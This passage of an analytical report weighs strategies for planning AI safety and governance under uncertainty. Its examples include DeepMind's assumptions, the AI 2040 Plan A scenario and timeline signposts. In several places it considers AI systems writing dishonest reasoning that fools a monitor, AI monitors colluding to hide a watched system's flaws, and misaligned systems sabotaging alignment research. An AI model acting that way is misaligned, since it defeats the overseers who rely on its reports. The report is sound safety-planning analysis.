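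They demonstrated the method on sustainable development in the 21st century. Their first candidate plans increased by a fixed amount the rate at which economies cut pollution per unit of output. They searched and found many futures in which the most promising of these plans did badly by measures that gave weight to the environment or to poorer countries, and no other fixed increase did well in every future. They next tried plans that set milestones and adjusted policy over time, but a more aggressive search found futures in which those failed too. They then added another layer of adjustment and named the resulting plan Safety Valve. It did well in nearly all futures.

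They brought in probabilities only at that point, varying the likelihood of the remaining bad futures to find out how likely someone would have to think those futures were before choosing another plan. In the government's example, the thresholds were 5 and 53 percent. Leaving probabilities until last saves planners from arguing about ones that would not affect their choice.

*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes a Southern California water agency whose 25-year plan took no account of climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 cases and counted a failure whenever total costs were at least 20 percent above the agency's best estimate. The plan failed in about 120 cases, mainly when less rain fell, less of that rain reached underground reserves, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. RAND then kept the plan's immediate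 actions but had the agency compare projected supply and demand every five years and respond if the gap grew too large. This change alone cut the failures to about 30.

A second case shows how one hidden assumption can reverse a conclusion. In 2007, the US Congress debated whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. Two government bodies estimated that renewal would cost taxpayers money, but they had assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. RAND varied 17 factors and found that the likelihood of a large attack and the share of uninsured losses that Congress would cover mattered most. The guarantee saved taxpayers money at almost any share above zero.

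Both accounts come from the researchers who developed the method, and neither is a controlled comparison with another way of planning. The water case is still decent evidence for staged plans in general, because the plan improved so much without any change to its first steps. It is weaker evidence for AI, where a review every five years would be far too slow. Water agencies also have models of rainfall and demand, whereas nobody has a tested model of how an inspection regime affects the chance of losing control of an AI system.

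Planners can still use the method on narrower questions. One example is the developer who plans to have automated monitoring ready for month-long AI projects by May 2027, 15 months after the release of Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows how many months after that release the time horizon would reach 167 hours, or one working month, for different doubling times and true starting horizons.

| Doubling time | Start at 6 hours | Start at 12 hours | Start at 24 hours |
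|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 14.4 | 11.4 | 8.4 |
| 4 months | 19.2 | 15.2 | 11.2 |
| 5 months | 24.0 | 19.0 | 14.0 |
| 6 months | 28.8 | 22.8 | 16.8 |
| 7 months | 33.6 | 26.6 | 19.6 |

The monitoring is late in the five cases below 15 months. Three of them have a doubling time of three months, and the other two combine a 24-hour start with a doubling time of four or five months. The developer could add a rule that restricts agents to short projects if the time horizon passes 40 hours before the monitoring is ready. Going from 40 to 167 hours takes about 2.1 doublings, so the developer would have six months' warning even with a three-month doubling time. The revised plan works if the restriction takes three months to put in place.

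The next step is to look for scenarios in which the revised plan fails. With a doubling time of 45 days, as might happen if AI research became self-accelerating, the warning shrinks to about 93 days, which leaves almost no margin. Lowering the trigger to 20 hours would give about 138 days, but the developer would then restrict its agents sooner in scenarios where the monitoring would have been ready anyway. The developer can now weigh the drawback of restricting agents too early against the danger of having too little warning, which is easier than arguing about whether takeoff will be fast.

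### Rating what governments must be able to do

In August 2026, Mengesha and colleagues published a pilot of *capability-based planning* for AI crises. Defence and homeland security planners already use this approach, in which they list what a government might need to do in an emergency and check how many scenarios call for each action. The pilot covered four classes of threat, and for each class the researchers chose three questions with two possible answers each.

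| Threat class | Questions used to vary the scenarios |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | Is access to the AI concentrated or widespread? Is the harm tangible? Has AI recursively improved itself? |
| Concentration of power | Does someone intend the outcome? Do they have authority to use the AI this way? Does a human approve the critical action? |
| AI and biology | Does someone intend the outcome? Do they have authority? Is access concentrated or widespread? |
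| AI and cyberattacks | Does someone intend the outcome? Is access concentrated or widespread? Does a human approve the critical action? |

Three such questions give eight combinations per class, or 32 scenarios in all, although the paper also gives totals of 28 and 29. When several scenarios fitted a combination, the researchers preferred the more severe one. They wanted the scenarios to vary along stated dimensions so that readers could see what the set might be biased towards.

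They defined a capability as an action applied to a target, such as containing an AI system that is already in use. For each capability and scenario, they first answered three yes-or-no questions, called gates. Does the scenario create a need for the capability? Could a competent government use it in time without special preparation? Would the response fail without it? They then rated its effectiveness and harmful side effects on coarse three-point scales, because a few raters can produce a reliable order more easily than precise scores.

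The researchers could then apply several decision rules to the same ratings. Under each rule, a capability's score is the share of scenarios in which it meets the conditions.

| Rule | What a capability must do to count in a scenario |
|---|---|
| No-regret | Meet a need and be at least partly effective, without severe side effects |
| Decisive-only | Change the course of the crisis, without severe side effects |
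| Do-no-harm | Be at least partly effective, at no cost beyond money and effort |
| Load-bearing | Be at least partly effective and have no substitute |
| Worst-case | Meet the load-bearing conditions in a scenario that threatens human existence |

All five rules are forms of satisficing, because they count how often a capability is good enough. This includes the no-regret rule, which does not measure regret in Savage's sense despite its name.

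Most of the rules gave similar rankings, with mobilising government institutions and taking joint action with other countries near the top almost every time. The exception was the decisive-only rule. Under it, mobilising institutions met the conditions in only about one of the 28 scenarios (4 percent), while containing deployed AI systems led with about nine (32 percent). Containment matters in fewer crises than coordination does, but it can stop a crisis, which coordination rarely does.

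Mengesha and colleagues suggest that if this pattern holds, governments could act before agreeing on how much risk to accept. The similarity is weaker evidence than it appears, because the rules overlap. Anything that passes the do-no-harm rule also passes the no-regret rule, and anything that passes the worst-case rule also passes the load-bearing one. The only rule that demanded greater effectiveness was also the only one that changed the order. A government that mainly wants to stop a catastrophe would therefore have reason to choose differently from one that wants to be useful in most emergencies.

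The pilot also raises a problem for any ranked list of capabilities. In some loss-of-control scenarios, the researchers judged 12 of the 13 rated capabilities indispensable. If a government had an independent 90 percent chance of having each of the 12 ready, it would have only a 28 percent chance of having them all ready. Funding only the top six might then achieve very little. Preparation also matters most for loss-of-control threats. In 62 percent of those cases, a government could not improvise a capability it needed, compared with 36 percent for cyberattacks.

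The researchers are cautious about these results. They rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, none more than twice, and supplied the ratings themselves instead of consulting a large expert panel. The worst-case results rest on only seven scenarios that threatened human existence. They also point out that when probabilities are left out, the choice of scenarios implicitly weights the results, so the method is not neutral. Their scenarios fit the British Take-Off scenario much better than Slow Burn. That suits a study of crises but would exaggerate the value of emergency powers in an overall budget. The pilot is useful mainly for showing that a small team can build such a table, and its ranking should not yet guide spending.

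### Sorting policies by their dependence on timelines

Sarma and colleagues divide policies into two groups without scoring them. Some are worth having whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through an entirely different technical approach. These include technical expertise, evaluation capacity, ways to track progress and forums for international coordination. Other policies make sense only on particular timelines. The case for strict near-term safety requirements depends on powerful AI being close, while the case for waiting to see how jobs change depends on it being further away. Officials should state these timeline assumptions openly and set a procedure for reviewing them.

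Sarma and colleagues also match three areas of policy to different kinds of evidence. Security policy should respond when someone demonstrates a dangerous capability, so governments need access to systems before release. Governments also need to judge whether a new capability helps attackers more than defenders. In this area, Sarma and colleagues would plan for the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being late is worse than being early.

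Labour policy can wait for measurable effects such as lost jobs, but the laws and administration behind unemployment insurance, retraining capacity and portable benefits take years to put in place. Sarma and colleagues would therefore build these systems in advance and expand them when the data justify it, as in the staged plan. They accept that gradual adjustment could fail if AI suddenly automated a wide range of office work, since displaced workers might have no comparable jobs to move into. So preparing the benefit system is robust, but relying on retraining is contingent on a slow transition.

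Sarma and colleagues think innovation policy should continue whatever the timeline, because research programmes and training take years to produce results and are expensive to stop and restart. This is the least convincing of the three. Support for university research may be useful in every scenario, but public money that speeds up the most advanced AI could do harm if a takeoff is near and alignment is unsolved. Sarma and colleagues also treat American leadership in AI as a goal, and someone more concerned with slowing a dangerous race would not call the same subsidy robust. Planners should check each item in an innovation budget against the takeoff scenario before treating it as independent of the forecast.

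### Testing a plan inside one story

A plan can receive a score in a table even if nobody has thought it through. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends that anyone proposing a policy write a plausible, detailed story in which the policy makes the world better. The writer keeps asking what happens next and whether each company and government is acting in its own interest. This method, called *scenario scrutiny*, tests a single plan in depth, whereas scenario planning explores many possible futures.

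The group found such a problem in its own work. In a scenario it was writing, the United States and China agreed to pause AI development before either had AI that could outperform the best human programmers. The writers then realised that much of the technology each country would need to check the other's compliance did not exist. They added, earlier in the story, an urgent programme to develop it, and this changed their real policy priorities. In a table, "international pause" might have scored highly for a takeoff with no indication that it depended on work that had to start years before.

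Writing the story can also show that a policy does not address the main danger. The AI Futures Project gives the example of legal liability for AI developers whose systems cause harm. In its scenario *AI 2027*, the leading American company must decide whether to keep using a powerful system that it may not control, while a Chinese rival is two months behind. The threat of a lawsuit does little to change that decision. The group accepts that liability could still help against other dangers, such as people misusing AI, or as part of a larger package. Supporters of liability would need to describe a future in which it makes a difference and say how likely that future is.

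The government's staged plan can go through the same test. Suppose AI progress speeds up in January, and in March the evaluation team reports that a signpost has appeared. The company disputes the finding and refuses further access. The finance ministry approves a larger budget in June, and the new staff receive their security clearances in November. By then, the company has replaced the model twice. Judged by this story, the plan looks closer to the score of 20 than to the original 50. The government could address these problems by approving the emergency budget in advance, clearing reserve staff now and giving the evaluation team a legal right of access.

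A persuasive story is weak evidence that a plan will work, because a writer can bend events to suit the plan. The AI Futures Project treats scrutiny as a minimum requirement and compares it to asking a construction firm for blueprints before awarding a contract. It also warns that readers may argue over minor details, that writers may become more confident while still confused about parts they skipped, and that both may rely too much on one story. It suggests writing several stories with different starting conditions. Planners with time for only one could choose the scenario in which their plan's score is low and doubtful, which for the staged plan is the takeoff.

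## Safety plans that rest on a single view

Sometimes no plan does acceptably well in every scenario, or the only one that does requires too many resources. A research group with five members can't prepare for every kind of takeoff, and a developer usually has to build its safety tools around the training method it already uses. Planners then have to plan around one alternative, or one part of a range. This can be reasonable, depending on what happens if they are wrong.

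### When one view is enough

A single-view plan is defensible if it meets at least one of five conditions:

- Its assumption is agreed.
- It is cheap or easy to reverse.
- If the assumption fails, people will notice quickly and the damage will be mild.
- Other plans cover the other views.
- Action makes a difference only in the future that the plan assumes.

Like the tests for agreed and alternative assumptions, these conditions are informal, but a short calculation shows why they matter. Let *p* be the probability that the view is right, *G* the net gain from the plan if it is, and *H* the net loss if it isn't. The plan is worth adopting if *p × G* is larger than *(1 − p) × H*, which means

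p > H ÷ (G + H)

An agreed assumption has a *p* close to 1. *H* is small for a plan that needs few resources, can be reversed, or whose failure would be noticed quickly. *H* also includes the harm from neglecting other futures, which disappears if someone else is preparing for them or if no preparation would help.

Suppose a developer can spend $10 million on a monitor that reads the reasoning its AI agents write out. If that reasoning is honest, the monitor prevents $200 million of damage, for a net gain of $190 million. If it isn't, the developer loses $10 million. The monitor is worth buying if the chance of honest reasoning is above 5 percent. But suppose the monitor gives no warning when the reasoning isn't honest, and the developer trusts it enough to give the agents riskier work, which causes a further $180 million of damage. The loss is then $190 million, and the threshold rises to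 50 percent.

The last condition is easy to abuse. A planner who cares mostly about fast takeoffs may declare, without checking, that nothing can be done in slower ones. Anyone who relies on this condition should list the actions they considered for the other futures and explain why each would fail. They should also keep their forecast separate from their choice of which future to prepare for. Someone may prepare for AGI in 2028 because preparation matters most in that scenario, but that choice is not evidence that AGI will arrive in 2028.

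### Google DeepMind's five assumptions

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind intended to prevent AI from severely harming humanity. It considers systems that match or exceed the top 1 percent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It concentrates on misuse, in which a user wants to cause harm, and misalignment, in which the AI system knowingly acts against its developer's intent. The paper is unusually useful to planners because it states the assumptions behind the approach and, for some of them, what would happen if they were false.

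| Assumption | Kind | Consequence for the approach |
|---|---|---|
| Developers will keep using the current paradigm | One alternative | Safety methods fit today's way of training models |
| AI will not stop improving at human level | One alternative | AI systems help people to oversee AI systems |
| The arrival date is uncertain, but 2030 is plausible | Range | Safeguards must be quick to put in place at any time |
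| Automated research may accelerate progress | Both alternatives remain open | AI may take over more of the safety work |
| Capabilities will not jump without a jump in inputs | One alternative | Developers can test as they go and defer distant dangers |

The three fixed views carry different risks. If AI stopped improving at human level, Google DeepMind would have built stronger oversight than it needed, which would do little harm. It would matter much more if Google DeepMind were wrong that the current paradigm will continue or that progress will be continuous, because its choice of safety methods depends on both assumptions.

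Shah and colleagues define the current paradigm broadly, as growing computing power and data, learning and search, which turn these into capabilities, and algorithms that use them more efficiently. They give six reasons to expect it to last until at least 2030. These inputs have driven past progress, they can plausibly keep growing at historical rates, and more of them should keep producing better systems. A rival paradigm would start without comparable expertise and capital, researchers have less incentive to look for one while present methods work, and no mature alternative shows similar promise.

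The reasons to expect the current AI paradigm to last are good for the next few years of human research. They are weaker if AI takes over the research, because rapid automated research makes a new paradigm more likely. The same approach includes automated research as a plausible assumption. A planner who accepts that research will accelerate should therefore be less confident that the current paradigm will last once the acceleration begins.

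### Safeguards for any date

Shah and colleagues call their approach "anytime" because they want to be able to put safeguards in place quickly whenever they are needed. They therefore favour methods that developers can easily add to the current training process. This is a sensible way to handle a wide range of dates, because a developer who always has a usable set of safeguards doesn't need to choose a percentile of the arrival dates and work backwards from it.

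Google DeepMind's main approach still favours early dates. A measure that takes 15 years to develop could be ready if AGI arrives in 2045, but it doesn't fit an approach that must be usable next year. Shah and colleagues accept this limitation and say that slower research also deserves investment, including agent foundations (the theory of goal-directed systems) and mathematical methods for proving that software behaves as intended. The main approach is therefore easier to defend if universities or public funders support the slower work and other plans cover the other views.

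### If progress stalls or the paradigm changes

If AI progress nearly stops before AI can cause severe harm, much of the research behind the approach will lose its value. Shah and colleagues say the approach would then fail "relatively gracefully", because the dangers it addresses would also recede. This meets the condition of mild failure. But if progress stalled after AI had acquired dangerous abilities, criminals could still misuse the existing models, so developers would still need the safeguards.

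Shah and colleagues write that a new paradigm would make many of their plans inappropriate and that Google DeepMind would have to fundamentally reconsider them. Whether this is acceptable depends on how much warning the company gets. It would have time to prepare if the new method first appeared in published research and took three years to catch up with current methods. But if a competitor developed the method in secret, Google DeepMind might not learn of it until the competitor released a dangerous system.

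The defence against misuse depends on another assumption, that dangerous abilities will first appear in advanced models built by a few developers. Google DeepMind can then restrict access to its models and protect them from theft. Shah and colleagues point out that a dangerous system might instead consist of several parts that are each easy to copy. If a developer added safeguards to one part, an attacker could rebuild that part without them. Even if the assumption holds, an attacker could switch to a model from any company with weaker safeguards.

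### Continuity when progress accelerates

Continuity is the most dangerous assumption to get wrong. Shah and colleagues think that if developers went in a single step from the chatbots of 2025 to systems that could replace all human work, some major unforeseen problem would very likely arise. They expect gradual increases in computing power and research effort to produce gradual increases in capabilities, but they don't assume that capabilities will rise slowly from month to month.

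Suppose a developer reviews its safeguards each time effective computing power (computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) has grown fourfold, and each review takes eight weeks. If effective computing power grows 12-fold a year, the low end of the recent pace that the Centre for Future Generations describes, there are about 29 weeks between review points. If automated research makes growth ten times faster, there are less than three weeks between them. The developer would then pass two more review points before finishing the first review, even though capabilities had grown without a sudden jump.

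The proposed solution is for AI to speed up safety work too. Shah and colleagues expect safety work to keep pace in the near future because safety and capability researchers share many tasks, such as running experiments and creating datasets. They say it is hard to predict which kind of research will benefit more later. So if acceleration happens, an approach that was meant to work with or without it also has to assume that AI will help safety research about as much as capability research.

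Continuity also lets Google DeepMind postpone work on some dangers until there is more evidence about them. One is goal drift, in which a system learns so much while in use that its goals change and its safety training no longer applies. Shah and colleagues considered this unlikely without new model architectures, partly because AI systems were poor at learning unfamiliar skills on the spot. They mentioned ARC-AGI, a benchmark of puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI, as a test of this ability. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *Claude Opus 5* that the model of that name had scored 97.5 percent on the benchmark's first version.

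That score removes one reason for postponing the problem, though it doesn't show that any model's goals have drifted, and limits on how models reason were a separate part of the argument. Shah and colleagues themselves advised developers to keep monitoring this ability.

### Nearcasting

Planners can also adopt a single view temporarily, to help them think. In *nearcasting*, they ask what people should do if transformative AI were built with methods like today's and arrived in a world much like today's. A nearcast might imagine a company that expects to be able to build transformative AI within a year. The company can delay its release by six to 24 months for safety without a competitor launching something similar in the meantime.

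A concrete case like this helps people find problems they would miss in a general discussion, such as who in the company would decide to end the delay. It also focuses attention on early arrival, when advance preparation is most valuable because there is the least time to react. Planners can repeat the exercise every year or two and see how their advice changes. Nearcasting easily meets the condition of using few resources and being reversible.

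A scenario becomes riskier when planners copy its assumptions into a real schedule. A planner who assumes for convenience that the world will be much like today's a year before transformative AI arrives has also assumed a fast takeoff, which is a disputed alternative. The assumption that a company can delay without competitors overtaking it is also questionable. Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was a little less than twice that of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is a lead of less than four months if time horizons double every four months. The measurements are imprecise, but a company that counted on a 24-month delay would need a much larger lead or an agreement with its competitors.

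Fixing the scenario doesn't settle the remaining disputes. Two analysts worked through a nearcast and estimated an imaginary company's chance of avoiding an AI-caused existential catastrophe. One put it at 25 percent and the other at 56 percent. They agreed on the situation but disagreed about how hard the company's task would be.

The order of a plan's stages can also depend on a single view. A developer that plans to introduce its strongest security when its models become broadly superhuman is assuming that no government will make an all-out effort to steal an earlier model. But a model that makes AI researchers five times as productive could be worth such an effort long before then. If a foreign government might think so, the developer should base its level of security on how much a model speeds up research.

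### Chains of conditions

Some critics of long safety plans argue that they chain together too many conditions. If a plan needs eight independent conditions, and each has a 90 percent chance of holding, the chance that all of them hold is 0.9⁸, or 43 percent. If a plan instead has three independent routes to success, each with only a 60 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.4³, or 94 percent. These critics conclude that planners should add routes before they refine any single one.

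The arithmetic depends heavily on the assumption of independence. Conditions for AI safety often have common causes. If alignment proves very hard, for example, several safety methods may fail together. Suppose each of the eight conditions has a 50 percent chance of holding in one possible world out of five and is certain to hold in the other four. Each condition still has a 90 percent chance overall. Suppose also that each of the three routes has a 20 percent chance of working in one world out of three and an 80 percent chance in the other two. Each route still has a 60 percent chance overall.

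| Plan | Independent | Failures occur together |
|---|---|---|
| Eight conditions, all needed, 90 percent each | 43 percent | 80 percent |
| Three routes, one needed, 60 percent each | 94 percent | 82 percent |

The advantage of the three routes falls from 51 percentage points to two. These examples assume strong links, and weaker links would preserve more of the advantage. The examples show that counting conditions or routes is a poor way to judge a plan. A planner has to ask what could make several of them fail at once.

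Google DeepMind's approach has two lines of defence against misalignment. The company first tries to train an aligned model, then uses monitoring, access controls and other security measures to limit the damage if the training fails. Both use what Shah and colleagues call *amplified oversight*, in which AI systems help people to judge work too difficult to check alone. For example, two copies of a model might each show a human judge the flaws in the other's answers. Google DeepMind would use amplified oversight to train models and also to examine the most suspicious behaviour that its monitors find.

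If the copies learned to hide each other's flaws, both defences would weaken. Shah and colleagues say that a safety argument based on supervision must hold even if the AI monitors collude with the system they are watching. Limiting what a model can access is a more independent defence because it doesn't rely on another model's honesty. A planner who wants varied defences would therefore gain more from strengthening these limits than from adding another AI monitor of the same kind.

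The second line of defense, guarding a system that may be misaligned, also can't replace the first, aligning it, for every purpose. Google DeepMind expects that AI systems may eventually have to align their own successors, which is called *bootstrapping*. An aligned system would try its best to do this. A closely guarded misaligned system might do no severe harm but still sabotage research that people can't easily check. The risk of failure also compounds over generations. If each generation has an independent 95 percent chance of aligning the next, the chance that ten in a row succeed is only about 60 percent.

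Adding methods takes effort from existing ones. Suppose a laboratory could give one method an 80 percent chance of working by putting everyone on it. If it divided its staff equally among three independent methods, each would need about a 42 percent chance of working for the laboratory to have the same 80 percent chance that at least one worked. If each had only a 30 percent chance, that overall chance would fall to 66 percent. So small groups often have good reason to specialise, while a government or a large funder is better placed to ensure that they don't all choose the same method.

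Safety work can also avoid relying on a chain of assumptions. *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* contrasts a plan with a playbook, which is a collection of actions that each improve the odds. People need a plan when they will almost certainly fail unless they achieve several unusual things, as when starting a company. The essay argues that AI risk is different because people have a reasonable chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if they make little extra effort.

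That reasonable chance is an assumption about how hard alignment is. If the starting chance is 50 percent, ten unrelated measures that each add one percentage point are clearly worthwhile. If it is 2 percent and no single measure raises it much, people need several unlikely things to happen together, and a playbook would only spread their effort too thinly.

### Plans for different political futures

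Planners can base their alternatives on political choices. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute compared four futures: an internationally coordinated halt, a US national project, light regulation of private companies, and a stand-off in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. They preferred the halt, which would first require an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work. A government could build much of this before deciding whether to use it, so much of the preparation is reversible even though the halt itself is drastic.

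AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, uses a similar set of alternatives to argue for one of them, which the group calls Plan A. The group stresses that the scenario is a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments act together to delay it until 2040.

*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a consultancy's column written with the help of AI, summarises the other options and the group's estimates. Readers who need exact figures should check the original, which the group keeps revising. In the table, takeoff means the time from the first fully automated coder to AI capable of taking over, and the last column gives the range of estimates from five of the six co-authors.

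| Plan | American policy | Takeoff | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI | Chance that the plan happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Slow down under a verified international deal, with open research | About 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| B | Sabotage China's AI programme and spend the extra lead on safety | 2 to 3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+ | Slow down through domestic regulation | About 1.5 years | 45% | 8–25% |
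| C | Leave it to the leading company to spend some of its lead on safety | About 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
| D | Race, with at least 1 percent of resources for safety | About 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |
| S | Halt progress at the frontier for at least a few years | No estimate | No estimate | No separate estimate |

The takeoff and safety figures are the median estimates of one author, Eli Lifland, and assume that the government tries each plan from early 2029. He said he was "very much not confident" in the precise numbers, but was confident that Plan A was much better than Plans B to D. Because the figures are the judgements of a supporter of Plan A, they are most useful for working out what the recommendation depends on.

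Plan A begins with crude measures that are easy to check. According to Hamamoto, the owners of large data centres and their suppliers declare what they have bought and sold, foreign inspectors visit, and both sides pause new training runs. By the end of the first year, each government is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 percent of its AI computing power. Research then resumes in the open, so that competitors and auditors can spot dangerous methods. In 2035, when AI matches the best human experts in every field, both sides stop increasing its capabilities and spend the following years on alignment.

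The partners also prefer progress from bigger data centres to progress from better algorithms, because they can switch off a data centre but can't recall a leaked algorithm. To discourage cheating, China builds new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, so each could destroy or seize the other's if the deal collapsed.

### Backing an unlikely plan

Plan A may be worth supporting despite its 3 to 15 percent chance of happening, because what matters to a supporter is how much their effort changes that chance. On Lifland's figures, moving from the race to Plan A raises the chance of avoiding a takeover by 47 percentage points. A campaign that made Plan A one percentage point more likely, at the expense of the race, would therefore reduce the chance of a takeover by about half a percentage point. For a catastrophe of this size, that could justify a large campaign.

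A fair comparison has to include less ambitious campaigns. Moving from the race to domestic regulation gains 20 points, so a campaign for regulation does more good if it is at least 2.35 times as effective at changing policy. It may well be, since it doesn't need China's consent. Hamamoto reports that the AI Futures Project moved in this direction in August, when it suggested starting with domestic regulation and aiming to expand it into an international agreement.

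That sequence depends less on a single view than the story in *AI 2040* does. If negotiations with China fail, the United States still has the regulation. The group's summary of Plan A for policymakers also recommends steps that would be useful under several of the alternatives, including increasing AI expertise in government, tracking computing power, and researching verification.

Scott Alexander, who helped with the writing, calls Plan A a wish list in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Critics complain that the story mixes realistic predictions with aspirations and relies on unlikely events. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz replies that anyone who thinks the plan will never happen should get to work on an alternative. His reply is fair to people who share the group's view of the danger, but it doesn't answer the complaint. Readers need to know which events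 the government can bring about and which it can only hope for, because only the second kind are assumptions.

### Objections to Plan A

In a discussion with the AI Futures Project, one critic raised the most damaging technical objection, which is that researchers might discover an algorithm so much more efficient than present methods that superhuman AI could run on modest hardware. Inspecting large data centres would then achieve little. A respondent pointed out that Plan A includes significant attempts to slow algorithmic progress, and another commenter estimated that about 90 percent of such progress requires large amounts of computing power. The critic also wanted governments to restrict the spread of new ideas between researchers. The AI Futures Project answered that this would make it harder for the public to assess the risks.

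Google DeepMind's approach and Plan A are vulnerable to the same event, even though one is a company's research programme and the other is a treaty. A new paradigm that needed little computing power could make many of Google DeepMind's safety methods obsolete and also let developers evade the treaty's inspectors. A funder who supported both to spread the risk would be less protected than they seemed. Work on detecting new paradigms early would help both.

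A second dispute is over how long an agreement between the two governments would last. According to Hamamoto, Alexander notes that the START and New START nuclear treaties held for decades, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. The AI Futures Project's modellers think there is only about a 10 percent chance that a covert project will reach the level of top experts undetected before 2040, but a roughly even chance that the deal will have collapsed or badly deteriorated by then.

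If Plan A's deal lasts only half the time, the cases in which it lasts can contribute at most 50 percentage points to Lifland's 72, even if none of them ends in a takeover. The other 22 would have to come from cases in which the deal broke down, so people would have to avoid a takeover in at least 44 percent of those. The corresponding figure for the race is 25 percent. The case for Plan A therefore rests partly on a belief that several years of slower progress and open research would leave people safer even after the slowdown ended. Critics who expect the deal to fail need to dispute that belief too.

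The durability of the deal is also the main reason the group prefers Plan A to a complete halt. It expects a halt to break down within about a decade, after which the race would resume with less progress on alignment than Plan A would have achieved. But it is sympathetic to a halt, which it considers a serious proposal and possibly the better plan. A planner who expects a halt to last 30 years, or alignment to take that long, has good reason to choose a halt.

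Other objections concern politics. A reader of the group's announcement argued that Plan A assumes political leaders will accept the AI safety community's view of superintelligence and China by 2028, and that the government will leave the technology in private hands. The first point is strong, because many politicians treat AI and China as separate subjects. The second is only partly right, since in Plan B the government merges the major companies' resources into a single project under the president's control. A commenter at Astral Codex Ten feared that concentrating political power to control AI could be worse than the danger it was meant to prevent. Someone with that view would rank the plans differently even if they accepted every forecast about AI.

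The economic forecasts matter less because the inspections and the training pause don't depend on the growth they predict. Hamamoto reports that James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute doubted the scenario's 50 percent economic growth in a single year. If growth were 5 percent instead, the generous payments to citizens in the story would have to shrink, and the deal might lose some public support.

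A wrong assumption about timing could do more harm. In the scenario, the two governments reach their agreement in 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2026 that he saw about a 50 percent chance of AI automating the whole research process by the end of 2028. If he is right, there is about an even chance that the agreement will come after the automation it was supposed to control. The story needs a date, but a government that adopted the plan would have to start on verification well before the 2028 election.

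### Choosing which future to work on

Supporters of a plan don't all have to work on it. Kokotajlo recommends Plan A, and 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that he thinks people are more likely than not to lose control of AI if the present race continues. Safety researchers who share both opinions could still spend their time preparing for the race to continue.

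The group's figures support such a choice. Hamamoto reports that the group's comparison allows for a million researcher-years of safety work under Plan A and only 200 under the race. A team of ten working for one year would add 5 percent to the total in a race but almost nothing under Plan A. The group also considers the race the most likely future. If extra safety research can change the outcome at all in so little time, a small team may do the most good by preparing for the race, even though it likes that plan least.

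This argument applies to technical research more than to politics. Diplomats and verification specialists can do little once a race has begun, so their work matters mainly if a deal is still possible. A funder could reasonably pay one group to prepare for a race and another to make a deal more likely. Each group's plan would rest on a single view, but would be easier to defend because the other plan existed.

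## Indicators and the revision of assumptions

A group preparing for an AI race or a treaty needs to know when its view of the future is no longer reasonable. So do planners with a full set of scenarios, because new evidence can move an assumption from one category to another. They can revise their assumptions faster and less arbitrarily if they decide in advance what to watch for and how to respond.

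### How assumptions change kind

An agreed assumption becomes an alternative when evidence contradicts it without establishing the opposite. Many forecasters assumed that AI companies would develop their models as fast as they could. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their training, so planners now need to consider both scenarios in which companies slow down and ones in which they don't.

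Planners can drop an alternative once it is too unlikely to change any decision. The £50 million programme in the earlier example was worth funding if the chance of a takeoff was above 2.5 percent. Suppose advisers start at 20 percent and then see evidence that is four times as likely if no takeoff is coming. Their new probability should be

0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 4) = 5.9 percent,

so the programme should continue. Another independent piece of evidence of the same strength would lower the figure to 1.5 percent, and the government could then cancel it. Adding a scenario takes less evidence, because an unnecessary scenario wastes a little of the planners' time while a missing one can ruin the plan.

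A range narrows when measurements improve, and it splits when planners find that their preferred plan changes within it. For example, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the estimate fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

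If the growth of time horizons sped up by the same factors, their doubling time would fall from 89 days to 64 days at 1.4 times the old pace, or to 47 days at 1.9 times. A planner whose safeguards would be ready in time with a 64-day doubling time but not with a 47-day one should split the range between those values and try to find out which explanation is right.

### Writing a signpost down

Signposts come from Assumption-Based Planning, but they are of little use unless planners have decided how to interpret them. For each load-bearing assumption, planners can record the five things shown in the table, which uses the example of a developer who needs six months to finish a monitoring system before its agents can carry out month-long projects.

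| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Signpost | The 50 percent time horizon of the developer's best model, including unreleased ones |
| Threshold | 42 hours |
| Who measures it | An outside evaluator, before staff start using each new model |
| Warning and lead time | Eight months of warning, for six months of work and two months of testing and decisions |
| What changes | Staff move to the monitoring project, and agents may work only on short projects until it is finished |

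The threshold follows from the other numbers. If the dangerous level is *H* hours, the work takes *L* months, measurement and decisions take *m* months and the time horizon doubles every *d* months, the signpost has to be no higher than

H ÷ 2^((L + m) ÷ d) hours.

With a working month of 167 hours and a doubling time of four months, this gives 42 hours. A doubling time of three months gives 26 hours, and one and a half months gives only about four. Claude Opus 4.6 was already well past four hours in February 2026. A developer who takes the fastest case seriously should therefore start work immediately, because no signpost on this measure can still give enough warning.

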